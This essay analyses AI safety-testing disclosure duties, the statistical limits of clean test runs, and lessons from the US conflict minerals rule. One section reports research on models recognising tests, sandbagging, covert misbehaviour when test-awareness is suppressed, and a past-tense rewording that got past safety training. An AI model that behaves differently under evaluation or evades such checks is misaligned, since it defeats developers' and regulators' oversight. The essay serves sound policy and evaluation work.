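# Disclosure duties on AI safety testing that do not require proof of safety

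## Reporting a safety test and vouching for its result

A disclosure duty on AI safety testing legally requires a developer to publish, or send to an authority, information about how it looked for dangers in an AI model and what it found. The developer breaches the duty by withholding this information or reporting it falsely, but a bad test result is not a breach. Safety certification, by contrast, is a signed or officially issued statement that a product meets a safety standard. The statement is wrong if the product does not meet the standard, even if the signatory was honest.

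For some time, legislators have written laws that require disclosure but not a guarantee of the result. The US conflict minerals rule makes companies inquire into the origin of certain metals without requiring them to be certain of the answer, and California's SB 53 makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans without having to prove that the plans work. What a developer can truthfully say after a test depends on both law and statistics.

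### What developers test for, and where they report it

The US state laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before releasing such a model, a developer usually runs capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do a given dangerous task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the safety plans of twelve developers. Nearly all the plans cover help with biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all cover cyberattacks. About half cover the automation of AI research. xAI and Naver explicitly list loss of control. Magic, a smaller developer, lists autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without its operators.

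A test of whether a model will help with weapons can be simple. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had one model write queries meant to elicit instructions for ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, then measured how likely other models were to give useful instructions.

Developers report results mainly in system cards, documents released with a model that describe its tests. They make their standing promises in a separate document, the frontier AI framework, which sets out how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risk, at what level of capability they will add safeguards, and sometimes when they will stop. Developers can also report to selected recipients without publishing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they share details of training only with governments,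 and share test results, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well.

### Seven duties and what would breach each

A hypothetical developer gives its model 300 requests for help with a biological weapon, collects one answer to each, and finds none of the answers harmful. A law could impose any of the duties below, listed roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Duty | Fact that would breach it | True sentence the developer could publish |
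|---|---|---|
| Say whether you tested | Silence, or a claim to have run a test that never took place | "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release." |
| Describe how | A missing or false account of the method | "We made 300 requests, once each, with the safeguards on, and two biologists graded the answers." |
| Report the results | Leaving out or misstating a result | "No answer was harmful. A failure rate of up to about 1% on such requests would be consistent with that." |
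| Inquire with reasonable care | A search that a competent tester would have thought inadequate, whatever it found | "We chose the method after reviewing the known ways of drawing out hidden abilities, and we followed up every warning sign." |
| Follow your own published plan | A departure from the plan, even a harmless one | "Our framework requires this test and a review by a second team. Both took place." |
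| State that the risk is acceptable | Disputed: either that the developer did not believe it, or that the risk was in fact too high | "We judge the risk of release acceptable, for the reasons given here." |
| Guarantee the outcome | One harmful outcome | None about the model that a test can support. The nearest is a promise about money: "If it does this harm, we will pay." |

A duty to report whether a developer tested its model, how it did so, and what the results were is a disclosure duty in the strict sense. A developer whose model fails every test meets this duty by reporting the tests and the failures.

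The duty of inquiry, a duty to investigate with reasonable care and in good faith, goes further because it governs what the developer does as well as what it says. So does a duty to follow one's own plan. A developer can meet both duties even if its model is unsafe. An outsider can check much of this through a process audit, which compares what the developer did with what it says it did, without judging the outcome. It is still unclear what counts as reasonable inquiry when the methods are this new.

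A developer's report becomes a certification when it states that the risk is acceptable. People disagree about what that statement commits the developer to. It may be an opinion, which is false only if the developer does not hold it or hides facts that undercut it, or a claim about the model, which is false if the risk exceeds the limit. A law that sets a limit and requires an officer to sign that the model falls below it requires certification, even if the drafters call it something else.

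A duty to follow a published plan can also make a developer vouch for a result. This happens when the plan commits the developer to an outcome, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, and not just to conduct, such as running a certain test before each release. In practice the plans are often too loose to commit a developer to much of either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The frameworks qualify important steps, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has kept a commitment. The scores compare written promises with the practices of much older industries, so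 they are little guide to how carefully anyone tests. But they do show that a duty to follow one's own plan can require less than a duty of reasonable care, even though the table lists it as the heavier duty.

### Why a clean test cannot prove absence

One reproduced failure shows that a model is capable of the dangerous behavior being tested, but a run without failures leaves some doubt about whether it is, which elementary statistics can quantify.

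Suppose that the model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, derives the same limit for trials in which no patient has the adverse event. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the limit is close to 3/n once n passes about 30.

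For the imaginary developer, n is 300 and the bound is 0.99%. If people make a million requests of the same kind, a failure rate at the bound means about 10,000 harmful answers. The true rate may be lower, even zero. But a model that fails once in a thousand requests would still pass this test about 74% of the time, so a pass does little to distinguish it from a model that never fails. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take roughly three million trials without a failure.

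Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same mathematics and argues against dismissing such tests. On her figures, 299 clean prompts keep the risk of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. She asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two candidate harm rates, one double the other. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the well-known public set AdvBench, shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. If it is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve its odds. A clean benchmark is therefore decent evidence about common failures but nearly worthless evidence about rare ones, which may well include catastrophic misuse.

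Forecasting can partly overcome this limit. Jones and colleagues note that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They estimated the probability that each query would produce the harmful output, even if it had not yet done so, rather than recording only pass or fail. They then extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method is useful for finding problems early, but it assumes that the test queries resemble the later ones and that the tail of the distribution keeps its shape. Across all their settings, it underestimated the worst query's risk about a third of the time.

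Medical researchers have faced this problem for longer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of medical studies, advises them to ask of any finding of "no serious adverse effects" how thorough the search was, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. A developer that reports only the result of an AI test leaves such questions unanswered, which is the practical case for requiring developers to describe their method.

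### When the test does not resemble use

The 1% bound rests on two assumptions, that the trials are independent and that test conditions match those of use. Both often fail.

The independence assumption is the first to fail when testers pad a question set. If the 300 requests are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model's answer to one wording determines its answer to the rest, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound on the failure rate rises to about 9.5%. Asking each question only once can also miss failures, because a model can refuse a request today and comply with the identical request tomorrow. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of runs even at the setting meant to remove randomness from the answers. Estimated failure rates for a prompt started near zero with few samples and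 stabilized only with more.

Measured safety also depends on the test format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compared models across test formats and the software that surrounds them in real products, reports differences of about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. A developer that tests a bare model with multiple-choice questions and then sells it as an agent has not measured the safety of that agent.

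A test result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing an ability out. Kaur points out that a harm rate always describes the model together with the testing procedure and the rule for scoring answers. In her illustration, which uses invented numbers, a procedure succeeds nine times in ten against a dangerous model and once in ten against a safe one. A single failed attempt with that procedure yields as much evidence as some 4,400 passive prompts at a harm rate of one in a thousand. Similarly, 300 clean answers to plainly worded requests bound the failure rate only for requests worded that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get it past a model's safety training. It also cites experiments in which models did worse under test than elsewhere, a pattern that researchers call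 sandbagging.

The hardest case is a model whose behaviour changes when a prompt looks like a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. These scores measure how well models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they raise the question unprompted or act on the answer.

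The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) brings together several laboratory findings. Anthropic examined its models' internal representations and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, against under 1% of real conversations. When OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about being under test, its covert misbehaviour rose. *SayDo* (2026), a study of language models controlling robots, found no systematic effect on outcomes overall, although one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. In one episode the model reasoned that the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse, then went ahead with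 a hazardous pour.

It is well established that models can recognize tests, but the effect on results varies from case to case. Even an occasional effect is serious for a developer that must declare the risk acceptable. In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a test finds scheming in 5% of runs, under a limit of 10%. If the rate in real use is 20 percentage points higher, it is 25%, and the declaration is false, though the reports of the test's method and result would still be accurate.

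*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to make test conditions much more like real use. Developers take real conversations with earlier models, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. This is still hardest for models that operate tools, because testers may have to rebuild the outside systems used in the original conversation.

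### The California Report's warning

Most readers of a system card will not do this arithmetic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should disclose their pre-release tests because these are early signs of how a model may affect society, but adds that people may read the tests "(potentially undesirably) as safety assurances". Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, and the group published it on 17 June 2025. It favours public reporting by developers backed by independent checks, an approach it calls "trust but verify", and takes no position on any particular bill.

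Its remedy was fuller disclosure. For outside evaluations, the public should learn how much time and access the testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to say what they found. Bommasani and colleagues also accepted that disclosure is limited, since developers can report only what they know and do not fully understand the risks of their own models. They therefore wanted legal protection for independent researchers who test models without the developer's invitation.

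The wording of a result also matters. "The model passed its biological weapons evaluation" and "none of 300 answers was harmful" can describe the same test, but the first lets readers assume a guarantee that nobody gave. A reporting law can require developers to state the number of trials, the conditions and the upper bound beside the result. Developers can do this without claiming that their models are safe.

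## The US conflict minerals rule: good-faith inquiry without certainty

Since 2013, US law has required manufacturers to investigate whether the metals in their products come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) or its neighbours, where armed groups have lived partly off mining. Many manufacturers cannot find out, but they must still publish an account of how they tried. Congress imposed this duty in section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. A harsher Senate bill of 2008 would have banned imports of certain products containing tin or tantalum ore mined by groups that committed serious abuses. Section 1502 only requires companies to disclose. Congress expected publicity to push them into checking their supply chains, which would cut the armed groups' income.

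The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wrote the rule that implements the statute. *Conflict Minerals* (2012), the release in which the SEC adopted the rule and answered some 420 comment letters, explains its reasoning. The rule does not forbid a company to use tin that financed a militia, so long as the company investigates where the tin came from and reports as required. A company that never asks where its tin came from breaks the rule, even if the tin financed no militia.

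### Who has to ask

Rule 13p-1 covers companies that file regular reports with the SEC and need conflict minerals for a product they make or hire others to make. The minerals are gold and the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten, and the Secretary of State can add others. The covered countries of origin are the DRC and the nine countries that border it.

The SEC left "necessary" and "contract to manufacture" undefined but gave guidance on both. A metal counts if someone put it in the product on purpose and the product needs it to work. A catalyst used to make the product does not count if it does not end up in the product. The rule covers a company with real influence over the materials, but not a shop that puts its own label on another firm's generic product. It covers mining companies only if they also manufacture.

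The SEC required every covered company to make some inquiry, however little of a metal it used. The amount may affect how much inquiry is reasonable.

### What counts as a reasonable inquiry

The first duty is a "reasonable country of origin inquiry". Under Form SD, the reporting form, the inquiry must be "reasonably designed to determine whether any of the conflict minerals originated" in the region or came from recycled metal or scrap. The company must also conduct the inquiry in good faith. The SEC added this requirement so that a company could not design a reasonable inquiry and then fail to carry it out.

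The SEC prescribed no steps for the inquiry. What is reasonable depends on the company's size, its products, its relations with suppliers and the tracing systems available at the time, so an inquiry that was adequate in 2013 could fall short once better tracing exists. The work can be considerable even for a modest firm. TriQuint, a chip maker, told the SEC it would have to research 450 materials at about three hours each, or roughly 1,400 hours in the first year. Apple had already counted 142 suppliers that used the metals and traced its metals as far back as the smelters.

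The SEC did describe one way to meet the standard. A company can obtain statements, directly from the smelter or refinery that processed its metal or through the company's direct suppliers, that identify the facility and show that the metal did not come from the region. The company needs a reason to believe the statements, such as an independent audit of the smelter, either through an industry scheme or as a published audit of that smelter alone. Smelters mix ore from different mines, and afterwards it is practically impossible to trace the metal to a mine except through the smelter.

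The company does not need an answer from every supplier. If it designed the inquiry reasonably, carried it out honestly and received replies indicating that its minerals come from outside the region, it may conclude that they do, provided it has not ignored warning signs about the minerals those replies do not cover. The SEC agreed with a commenter, for example, that a manufacturer that has found no sign of Congolese gold may declare that its gold is not from the region, even if it cannot trace a small amount of it.

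The company does not have to be certain of its conclusion, because the SEC thought that requiring certainty would be unreasonable and might impose undue costs. It also does not have to tell readers that its conclusion is uncertain. It may add, if true, that it designed its inquiry reasonably, performed it in good faith and reached its conclusion "at that reasonableness level".

### Why the SEC refused both extremes

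A company that finds a warning sign must go on to due diligence, a fuller and more expensive investigation of whether its information is true. The statute required a full report when minerals "did originate" in the region but did not say how a company should find that out, so the SEC had to decide which companies must do due diligence. Commenters gave it conflicting advice.

| Who would have to do due diligence | Who favoured this | The SEC's view |
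|---|---|---|
| Only companies that know their minerals come from the region | Several industry commenters, including the National Association of Manufacturers | Rewards companies for not finding out |
| Companies that know, or have reason to believe that their minerals may come from the region | Adopted; close to a suggestion by the jeweller Tiffany | Costs more than a test of knowledge, but less than either option below |
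| Companies that cannot show that their minerals come from elsewhere | The SEC itself, in its 2010 proposal | Makes companies prove a negative |
| Every covered company | Two of the law's sponsors, Senator Richard Durbin and Representative Jim McDermott | A plausible reading of the statute, but needlessly costly |

The SEC concluded that a test based only on what a company knows would reward companies for not asking where their minerals came from, and so undermine the purpose of the statute. For example, a company might learn that its tin passed through a smelter that buys ore from several countries, including the DRC, but not which country its own tin came from. Under a knowledge test, the company could stop there. If it asked further, the answer might oblige it to pay for due diligence and an audit and to publish a report, so it would be better off not asking.

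The 2010 proposal had the opposite fault. If just one of a manufacturer's hundreds of suppliers never replied, the manufacturer could not have shown that all its metal came from outside the Congo. It would have had to go through the whole procedure even though nothing suggested that any of the metal came from there.

The "reason to believe" test deals with a company that has seen a warning sign and would prefer to ignore it, but does less about a company that asks so few questions that it never sees one. Such a company can breach only the duty to design its inquiry reasonably, and outsiders will find that breach hard to spot. The SEC accepted that some companies would inquire too little and others too much. Its main safeguard against too little inquiry was to make companies describe their inquiries publicly. But the description need only be brief, and the SEC dropped a proposed duty to keep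 reviewable records. No auditor looks at an inquiry that ends without a warning sign, so a thin search that found nothing is the hardest failure to detect under the rule.

The SEC wrote that neither it nor the commenters had reliable evidence of the effect of each of these choices, so it could not quantify them, and its ranking of the options by cost is a judgment.

### Due diligence and the Conflict Minerals Report

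The SEC was more prescriptive about due diligence. The company must follow a nationally or internationally recognized framework from a body that consulted the public. In 2012 the only such framework was the guidance of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The SEC expected a common framework to make reports comparable, give auditors a standard to audit against and reduce the risk that someone would later judge a company's efforts unreliable.

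When a mineral has no framework, the SEC still requires the company to exercise due diligence, using its own judgment. If a framework appears before 30 June, the company must use it from the following calendar year, and if it appears later, the company gets an extra year.

Uncertainty about where minerals came from has different consequences at the two stages. During the first inquiry, a company that cannot trace some of its metal but has seen no warning sign has nothing more to do. If it has seen a warning sign, it must carry out due diligence, and then file a Conflict Minerals Report unless it determines that the minerals came from outside the region or from scrap. A company that still cannot tell must therefore file the report, just as it would if it had traced the ore to a Congolese mine.

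The report describes the due diligence and includes an independent audit. It also lists the products that the company has not found to be "DRC conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance or benefit armed groups in the region. For these products it gives the smelters or refineries, the country of origin and the company's efforts to locate the mine.

The SEC changed the wording of this list between its proposal and the final rule. The proposal would have made a company describe its products as "not DRC conflict free" even if it did not know whether they were. Tiffany objected that such a statement could turn out to be false. The final wording, "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", is accurate whether or not the products are in fact conflict free. For the first two years, or four for smaller companies, the SEC allowed a company that could not tell to write "DRC conflict undeterminable"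 and skip the audit. The SEC made this option temporary because a permanent one might again have rewarded companies for not finding out. A federal appeals court later held that making companies describe their products as not found to be conflict free violated their freedom of speech.

The SEC also decided that a product's conflict-free status depends on whether its minerals were financing armed groups when the company's supply chain bought and transported them. If a company buys ore from a peaceful mine and an armed group seizes the mine and the money the next day, the company may still call its product conflict free.

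### What the auditor vouches for

Form SD requires the auditor to assess whether the design of the company's due diligence, as described in its report, is "in conformity with, in all material respects, the criteria" of the framework the company used. The auditor must also assess whether the company's account of the measures it took is "consistent with the due diligence process that the registrant [the company] undertook".

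In this process audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed the due diligence framework and described its work accurately. The auditor gives no opinion on whether the due diligence was effective or whether the products are conflict free, and the list of products falls outside the audit. A company that failed to trace any of its tin can therefore still receive a clean opinion.

The SEC acknowledged that this audit had a narrower objective than its other audits, in which auditors give an opinion on whether a company's accounts fairly present its finances or whether its internal controls work. Commenters, including several from the accounting profession, had warned that it would be very difficult and expensive to check whether the search was effective or its conclusions were true. The SEC also pointed out that Congress had put the audit in the part of the statute on due diligence,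 separate from the part on products. It still thought the narrow audit was worthwhile because an outsider would confirm that the company had done the work it described.

The audit's objective affects its price and who can perform it. The SEC first estimated that an audit would cost $25,000. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, replied that this figure would fit only an audit of whether the company had described its due diligence accurately, and that a broader audit could cost far more. Under the applicable government auditing standards, people who are not certified public accountants can perform the audit if they meet certain training and quality control requirements, which opens the work to supply chain specialists.

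The statute requires a company to "certify" its audit, but the SEC interpreted this to mean only that the company must state in its report that it obtained one. No officer has to sign this statement, and the company does not vouch for the accuracy of the auditor's work.

### Filing, and liability for false statements

Companies file Form SD by 31 May each year for the previous calendar year and post the information on their websites. An executive officer signs the form. The SEC created a separate form to keep the disclosures out of the annual report, where senior executives' personal certifications might have covered them.

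Commenters disagreed about whether companies should "file" the information or merely "furnish" it. Under section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, investors can sue over misleading statements in documents that companies file. Ford and others objected that companies would be held responsible for facts known only to their suppliers and smelters. The SEC required filing anyway and replied that section 18 does not impose strict liability. A company is not liable if it proves that it acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false or misleading.

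An investor who sues under section 18 must also have bought or sold a security in reliance on the statement, at a price that the statement affected, and have lost money as a result. People in the Congo harmed by the trade have no claim under section 18. Companies also remain liable under the general rule against securities fraud for false statements that are material, meaning important enough to matter to an investor's decision. Failing to file a report can breach the Exchange Act. If the SEC finds a company's due diligence unreliable, the company's report does not satisfy the law.

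### One manufacturer, three inquiries

An imaginary company makes pressure sensors that contain tin solder and tantalum capacitors. It buys parts from 40 suppliers and asks them all in writing which smelters processed the metals and where the ore came from. The outcomes below follow the rule as the SEC adopted it and assume that the transition period has ended.

**Clean replies.** All 40 suppliers name smelters that have passed independent audits under an industry scheme, and their replies show that the ore came from Peru and Australia. The company compares the answers with what it knows of its suppliers and finds nothing odd. On Form SD, it states that its minerals did not originate in the DRC or a neighbouring country, and briefly describes its inquiry and the results. It needs no audit and has nothing more to do until the following year.

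**Silent suppliers.** Thirty-five suppliers answer as before. Five, which together supply about 2% of the company's tin, never reply despite two reminders. The company knows of nothing that connects them with central Africa. It may reach the same conclusion about all its minerals as in the first case and file the same kind of statement. The rule sets no minimum share of replies, but that conclusion would be much harder to justify if 20 suppliers had not replied.

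If the company learns, however, that one of the five suppliers buys tin said to come from a country with very little known tin ore, it has reason to believe that the tin may be Congolese. The OECD guidance lists this as a red flag, because smugglers need to name a plausible country of origin for their ore. The company then has to investigate further, even though that supplier provides only a very small share of its metal.

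**A smelter with mixed sources.** All 40 suppliers answer, but one names a smelter that buys ore from Bolivia, Indonesia and Rwanda and cannot say which ore went into the company's solder. The SEC gave a mixed smelter as its example of a reason to believe, in the absence of other information, that minerals may have come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or an adjoining country, such as Rwanda. The company must therefore carry out due diligence under the OECD guidance, which here might mean asking for purchase records and looking for an audit of the smelter.

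If the records show that the ore came from Bolivia, the company files no Conflict Minerals Report, but it describes its inquiry, its due diligence and the results on Form SD. If the records show that the ore came from Rwanda, the company must file the report with an audit, even if no armed group profited. In that case it may describe the sensors as conflict free. If the records don't show where the ore came from, the company must also file an audited report, and list the sensors among the products it has not found to be conflict free. The auditor would check that the company approached the smelter as it claims, but would not have to find out where the ore was mined. The company has complied with the rule in all three outcomes.

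### What staff enforced, and the rule in 2026

The rule has never operated quite as written. On 14 April 2014, weeks before the first reports were due, the appeals court struck down the product description. It rejected every other challenge to the rule, according to a 29 April staff statement by Higgins (2014), then head of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance. The staff expected companies to file on time and comply with everything the court had upheld, according to *Court Decision on Conflict Minerals Rule* (2014), a client notice from the law firm Shearman & Sterling.

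In January 2017 the SEC's acting chairman, Michael Piwowar, told staff to reconsider that guidance, according to JD Supra's *Conflict Minerals*. The courts sent the case back to the SEC soon afterwards, and on 7 April the division issued a new statement. In it, as quoted in Hunton Andrews Kurth's *SEC Throws a Change-up in Conflict Minerals Rule Compliance*, the division said it "will not recommend enforcement action" against companies that report only under paragraphs (a) and (b) of Form SD's main item. Those paragraphs cover the country of origin inquiry and the short account of it. Staff would no longer enforce paragraph (c), which covers the due diligence, the full report and the audit.

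This left the text of the rule unchanged but greatly weakened its central requirement. The rule still requires a company that finds a warning sign to follow it up, but the company has little to fear from the SEC's staff if it does not. Even so, most companies kept filing the full report, as Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End* observed in 2025. The law firm attributed this to habit and to uncertainty about how to apply the 2017 statement. Companies that had already built the procedures apparently saw little reason to drop them, so their behavior doesn't show whether a new law with the same gap would get the same result.

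The rule still applied to filings due on 1 June 2026. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* reports no notable regulatory change since the 2017 statement and notes that companies must still conduct the inquiry.

Some officials and lawmakers want to repeal or revise the rule. In 2025 Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, called section 1502 an "abject failure" and urged a re-evaluation. A bill to repeal the disclosure requirements, *119 HR 7085 RH* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), reached the House calendar in March 2026. On 2 June French Hill and Bill Huizenga, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, asked President Trump to terminate, revise or waive the requirements (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). They cited competition with China for minerals and a federal audit office's finding that the rule had not reduced violence in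 the DRC.

The President can terminate the requirements only by certifying that no armed groups are still directly involved in the mineral trade and benefiting from it. He can also have them revised, or waived for up to two years, on national security grounds. Congress would have to pass a law to end them for being ineffective.

Hill and Huizenga also argue that the standard is unrealistic, since the Commerce Department itself could not determine whether particular smelters had financed armed groups. The SEC had anticipated this difficulty, and a company can comply without resolving it. But the difficulty does make the reports less useful, because if nobody can trace the ore, even an honest account of a company's search won't tell readers whether sales of the metal funded weapons.

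### Minerals and models

The argument about incentives applies almost unchanged to AI testing. If a law required extra safeguards only from developers that know their model can help someone make a biological weapon, developers would have an incentive to test less thoroughly. A developer could ask each question once, make no effort to draw out hidden abilities, and stop at the first ambiguous answer. A duty triggered by a warning sign would remove part of that incentive. The warning sign could be a partly useful answer to a weapons question or evidence that the model recognized the test, just as a mixed smelter is a warning sign under the minerals rule.

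The audit could also be applied to AI developers, but their work would be harder to judge against an outside standard because they largely write their own frameworks. Manufacturers could use guidance that governments, companies and campaigners had agreed on. The SEC's provision for minerals without a framework is closer to AI developers' situation.

The analogy fails because the origin of a mineral is already settled, while AI testing is partly an attempt to predict future behavior. The tin in a sensor came from a particular mine, and no later event will change that, even if the records are lost or forged. Whether a model can complete a given task with given tools and prompts is likewise a fact about the model today. But what it will do after release depends on what users ask of it, which software others connect it to, and which ways around its safeguards people discover. The SEC could set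 the date of judgment at the purchase of the ore, but a developer that reports its tests accurately on release day may find the results out of date within a month.

A model may behave differently when it is tested, but ore does not change under inspection, even though suppliers may lie about it. A mineral's origin is also a yes-or-no matter, while a model's abilities come in degrees, so a legislator who borrowed the rule's trigger for a fuller investigation would have to decide how strong a sign of an ability must be to start one.

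A law on AI testing should not copy the SEC's permission to leave out the uncertainty. If the replies the sensor company received are true, its five silent suppliers leave it open to error on no more than 2% of its tin, so an unqualified statement of origin misleads readers very little. A developer with 300 harmless answers has no known total to compare them with, because the untested requests include all those that nobody has thought of yet.

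## What supply-chain and mine-safety reporting laws changed

The conflict minerals rule has not reduced violence in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and its critics in Congress cite this as a reason to end it. A reporting law can fail because companies publish too little for readers to act on, or because even informed readers have little influence over a harm that happens far away and has other causes. The minerals rule had both problems. A mine-safety reporting duty in the same Act of Congress largely avoided them, and injuries fell in the mines it covered.

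### Violence in the eastern Congo

The finding on violence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its October 2024 report on the rule was the last one the Dodd-Frank Act required it to write.

GAO ran a regression on monthly records of violent events from July 2004 to December 2022. It compared territories the rule was likely to affect most with those it was likely to affect less, before and after Congress passed the Act in July 2010. The first group consisted of territories in three provinces where the Congolese president had temporarily banned mining, and territories with a mine on a 2011 State Department map of conflict zones. The model controlled for lasting differences between territories and for anything that affected all of them in the same month, such as an election. It also controlled for mineral prices, rainfall, past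 violence and nearby violence.

Neither the likelihood of violence nor the number of violent events fell, and violence spread in affected territories with small-scale gold mines. In the average such territory, the rule was associated with a 43% to 95% rise in the likelihood of at least one violent event in a given month, compared with the years before the Act. GAO found no such spread around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Armed groups may have moved to the gold mines because gold is easier to smuggle and harder to trace, and because most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the rule does not cover.

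The regression cannot cleanly separate the rule's effects from those of other events in the provinces GAO used to define its affected group, such as the mining ban that began two months after the Act passed. The SEC disputed some of the methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its findings. Other researchers have found similar or worse effects. Jeffrey Bloem's 2023 study, which GAO cites, estimates that the Act roughly doubled the probability of conflict through 2016. Bloem suggests that miners who lost their jobs had more reason to join armed groups.

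Companies seem to have changed what they bought. Baik, Even-tov and colleagues found in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (2024) that demand for metal from certified smelters rose after the law took effect, and that public attention to the filings increased responsible sourcing. According to GAO's summary of their study, once companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten sites, and more likely in territories with an average number of gold sites. This suggests that pressure from buyers had some effect on the metals they could trace.

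Besides minerals, armed groups in the region make money from roadblocks, looting, kidnapping and taxes on crops, and they fight over land, ethnic grievances and the interests of neighbouring states. Even perfect company reports could not have done much about these other causes of violence. Experts told GAO that they would not expect the rule alone to reduce violence meaningfully. The violence figures are therefore a poor measure of whether a reporting duty changes the conduct of the companies that report.

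### What readers could learn from the filings

The filings themselves are a fairer test, and they were often uninformative. Jeff Schwartz, a law professor, read all the first-year filings by S&P 500 companies, more than 200 in total. His *Written Statement of Jeff Schwartz* (2015), given to a House subcommittee, lists the requirements that companies met least often.

| Requirement | Share of companies |
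|---|---|
| Describe products not found to be conflict free | 71% |
| Report due diligence findings to senior management | 55% |
| Amend supplier agreements | 51% |
| Set up a grievance procedure | 47% |
| Describe the search for the mine of origin specifically | 40% |
| List smelters and refiners | 31% |
| Adopt a risk management plan | 29% |
| List countries of origin | 20% |

Schwartz could count only what companies reported, so a company that amended its contracts without reporting it would lower the third figure. The highest figure also overstates what readers learned, because many companies described their products only as "apparel" or "household products", which doesn't help a shopper choose between two brands.

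Some companies left out smelter names because of how the rule was worded. Suppliers often named every smelter they used without saying which had processed the metal in a particular part. Companies then argued that they could not link any smelter to their own products and so had nothing to list. Of 134 companies that checked their smelters against an industry list of conflict-free facilities, only 50 published the smelters' names. Schwartz thought the companies' reading of the text was reasonable, though contrary to its spirit. He proposed requiring companies to list every smelter in their supply chains, whether or not they could match it to a product.

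It is even harder to know how many companies wrongly filed nothing, because an outsider cannot tell a company that ignored the rule from one that had nothing to report. The SEC had predicted nearly 6,000 filings in the first year and received about 1,300. Schwartz took the gap as a sign of significant noncompliance, but the SEC may also have overestimated how many companies use the metals.

Companies later learned more about their supply chains, but many still could not determine where their minerals came from. GAO examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings made in 2023, so its estimates are accurate to within about 10 percentage points. After their first inquiry, 63% of companies reached a preliminary conclusion about the origin of their minerals, up from 49% in 2015. Most of these companies concluded that the minerals might have come from the region. Nearly all companies then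 conducted due diligence. Of those, 62% still could not determine the origin, and none ruled the region out.

Only 15% of the companies that carried out due diligence said they could tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not. Seven of the 1,017 companies filed an independent audit. A company that honestly reports that it could not tell complies with the rule, but when most companies say this, readers cannot tell which of them searched carefully and still found no answer.

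### A clean report and a careful search

Even when filings let readers tell companies apart, readers did not necessarily reward the companies Congress intended. Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, sorted the filings of 2014 to 2016 into three groups: conflict free, undeterminable, and at higher risk of funding the conflict. Companies that moved into the conflict-free group had 2.6% lower revenue in the following quarter than they had earlier. High-risk filings had no statistically significant effect on revenue. Share prices fell about 1% relative to expectations around conflict-free filings and rose about half a percent around high-risk ones.

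Maciá suggests that consumers and investors may take an admission of risk as a sign of honesty, and doubt a company that claims to know its whole supply chain. But few shoppers probably read SEC filings, and companies that changed category may have differed in other ways. Still, the results count against the rule's assumption that the market would punish companies with riskier supply chains.

One reason a clean filing might not impress is that companies that searched harder evidently found more. The Responsible Sourcing Network, a non-profit, scored some of the companies out of 100, mostly on how well they investigated and managed the risk. Companies with conflict-free filings scored about 22 points lower, and those with high-risk filings about 11 points higher. Each extra point was also associated with 2.7% more quarterly revenue, or about 30% for ten points. That is too much to credit to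 the score alone, so better-run companies probably did better in other respects as well.

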